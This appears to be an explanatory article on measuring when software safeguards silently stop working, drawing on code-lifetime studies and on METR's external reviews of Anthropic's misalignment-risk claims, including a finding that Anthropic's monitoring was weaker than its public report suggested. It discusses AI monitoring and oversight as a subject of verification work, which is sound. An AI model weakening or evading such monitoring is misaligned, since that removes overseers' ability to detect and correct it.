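Refactoring can make surviving code look deleted. When an engineer moves `check_refund` to another file or renames it, a simple comparison of the two versions shows one function deleted and another created. Gurov estimates that counting moved and rewritten lines as deleted would cut the median life of a line of code from 3.0 years to 1.3. A study of safeguards can avoid this error by identifying each safeguard by the action it protects and the danger it addresses, rather than by its name.

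Finally, a group of 54 working safeguards excludes any that shipped broken, so researchers should separately report how many new safeguards fail their first probe. If most vestigial safeguards never worked, as with most of the dead methods that Caivano studied, testing before release matters more than testing for decay.

### How earlier studies measured code lifetimes

Gurov also reviewed how other researchers handle these problems, searching for studies of how long parts of a program last, including duplicated code, feature flags, logging statements and dead methods. Of 1,542 records, 50 studies qualified. Gurov could get open copies of only 25 of them, and 22 of those measured lifetimes.

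| Practice | Studies, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Used survival methods | 15 |
| Treated every way of disappearing as the same event | 20 |
| Fully explained how they followed code through moves and renames | 9 |
| Pooled many projects without allowing for differences between them | 8 |
| Compared groups as if every item were independent | 10 |

Most of the studies therefore handled censoring reasonably well, but few distinguished the ways code can disappear, and only Caivano's separated the removal of a dead method from its revival. Safeguards need the same distinction, because reconnecting a broken check and deleting it both end the latent period but leave the product in very different states.

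Gurov acknowledges that some of these choices suited the researchers' questions. An AI assistant did the coding, and studies available only from publishers are under-represented. Gurov repeated four of the corrections on a second group of 167 TypeScript projects and got broadly similar results, so the statistical problems probably apply elsewhere. The lifetimes don't carry over to safeguards, because a line of `check_refund` can stay in the code for years after the check has stopped working.

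### What outsiders can learn

People outside a company usually have to rely on what it publishes, which can look better than the full evidence. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to judge the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards.

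Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight", and it relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A review like this can show that public documents give too favourable a picture, but it can't estimate what share of safeguards are vestigial, because reading a company's description of its safeguards doesn't test them.

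*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that METR's researchers would have employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems. The October reviewers did not have this access. With it, an outside reviewer could in principle draw a random sample of safeguards and watch the probes run.

More access doesn't always mean the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a high level of access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence.

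A rate of vestigial safeguards should be easier to publish than that evidence. After repairing the faults, a company could release the sample size, the number of vestigial safeguards, the kinds of fault and the latent periods without naming any safeguard. For the rate to be credible, the company should finalize its inventory before the reviewer draws the sample. The reviewer should also independently pick a few protected actions and check that the inventory includes them. Otherwise, a company could get a perfect score by listing only the safeguards it had just tested.
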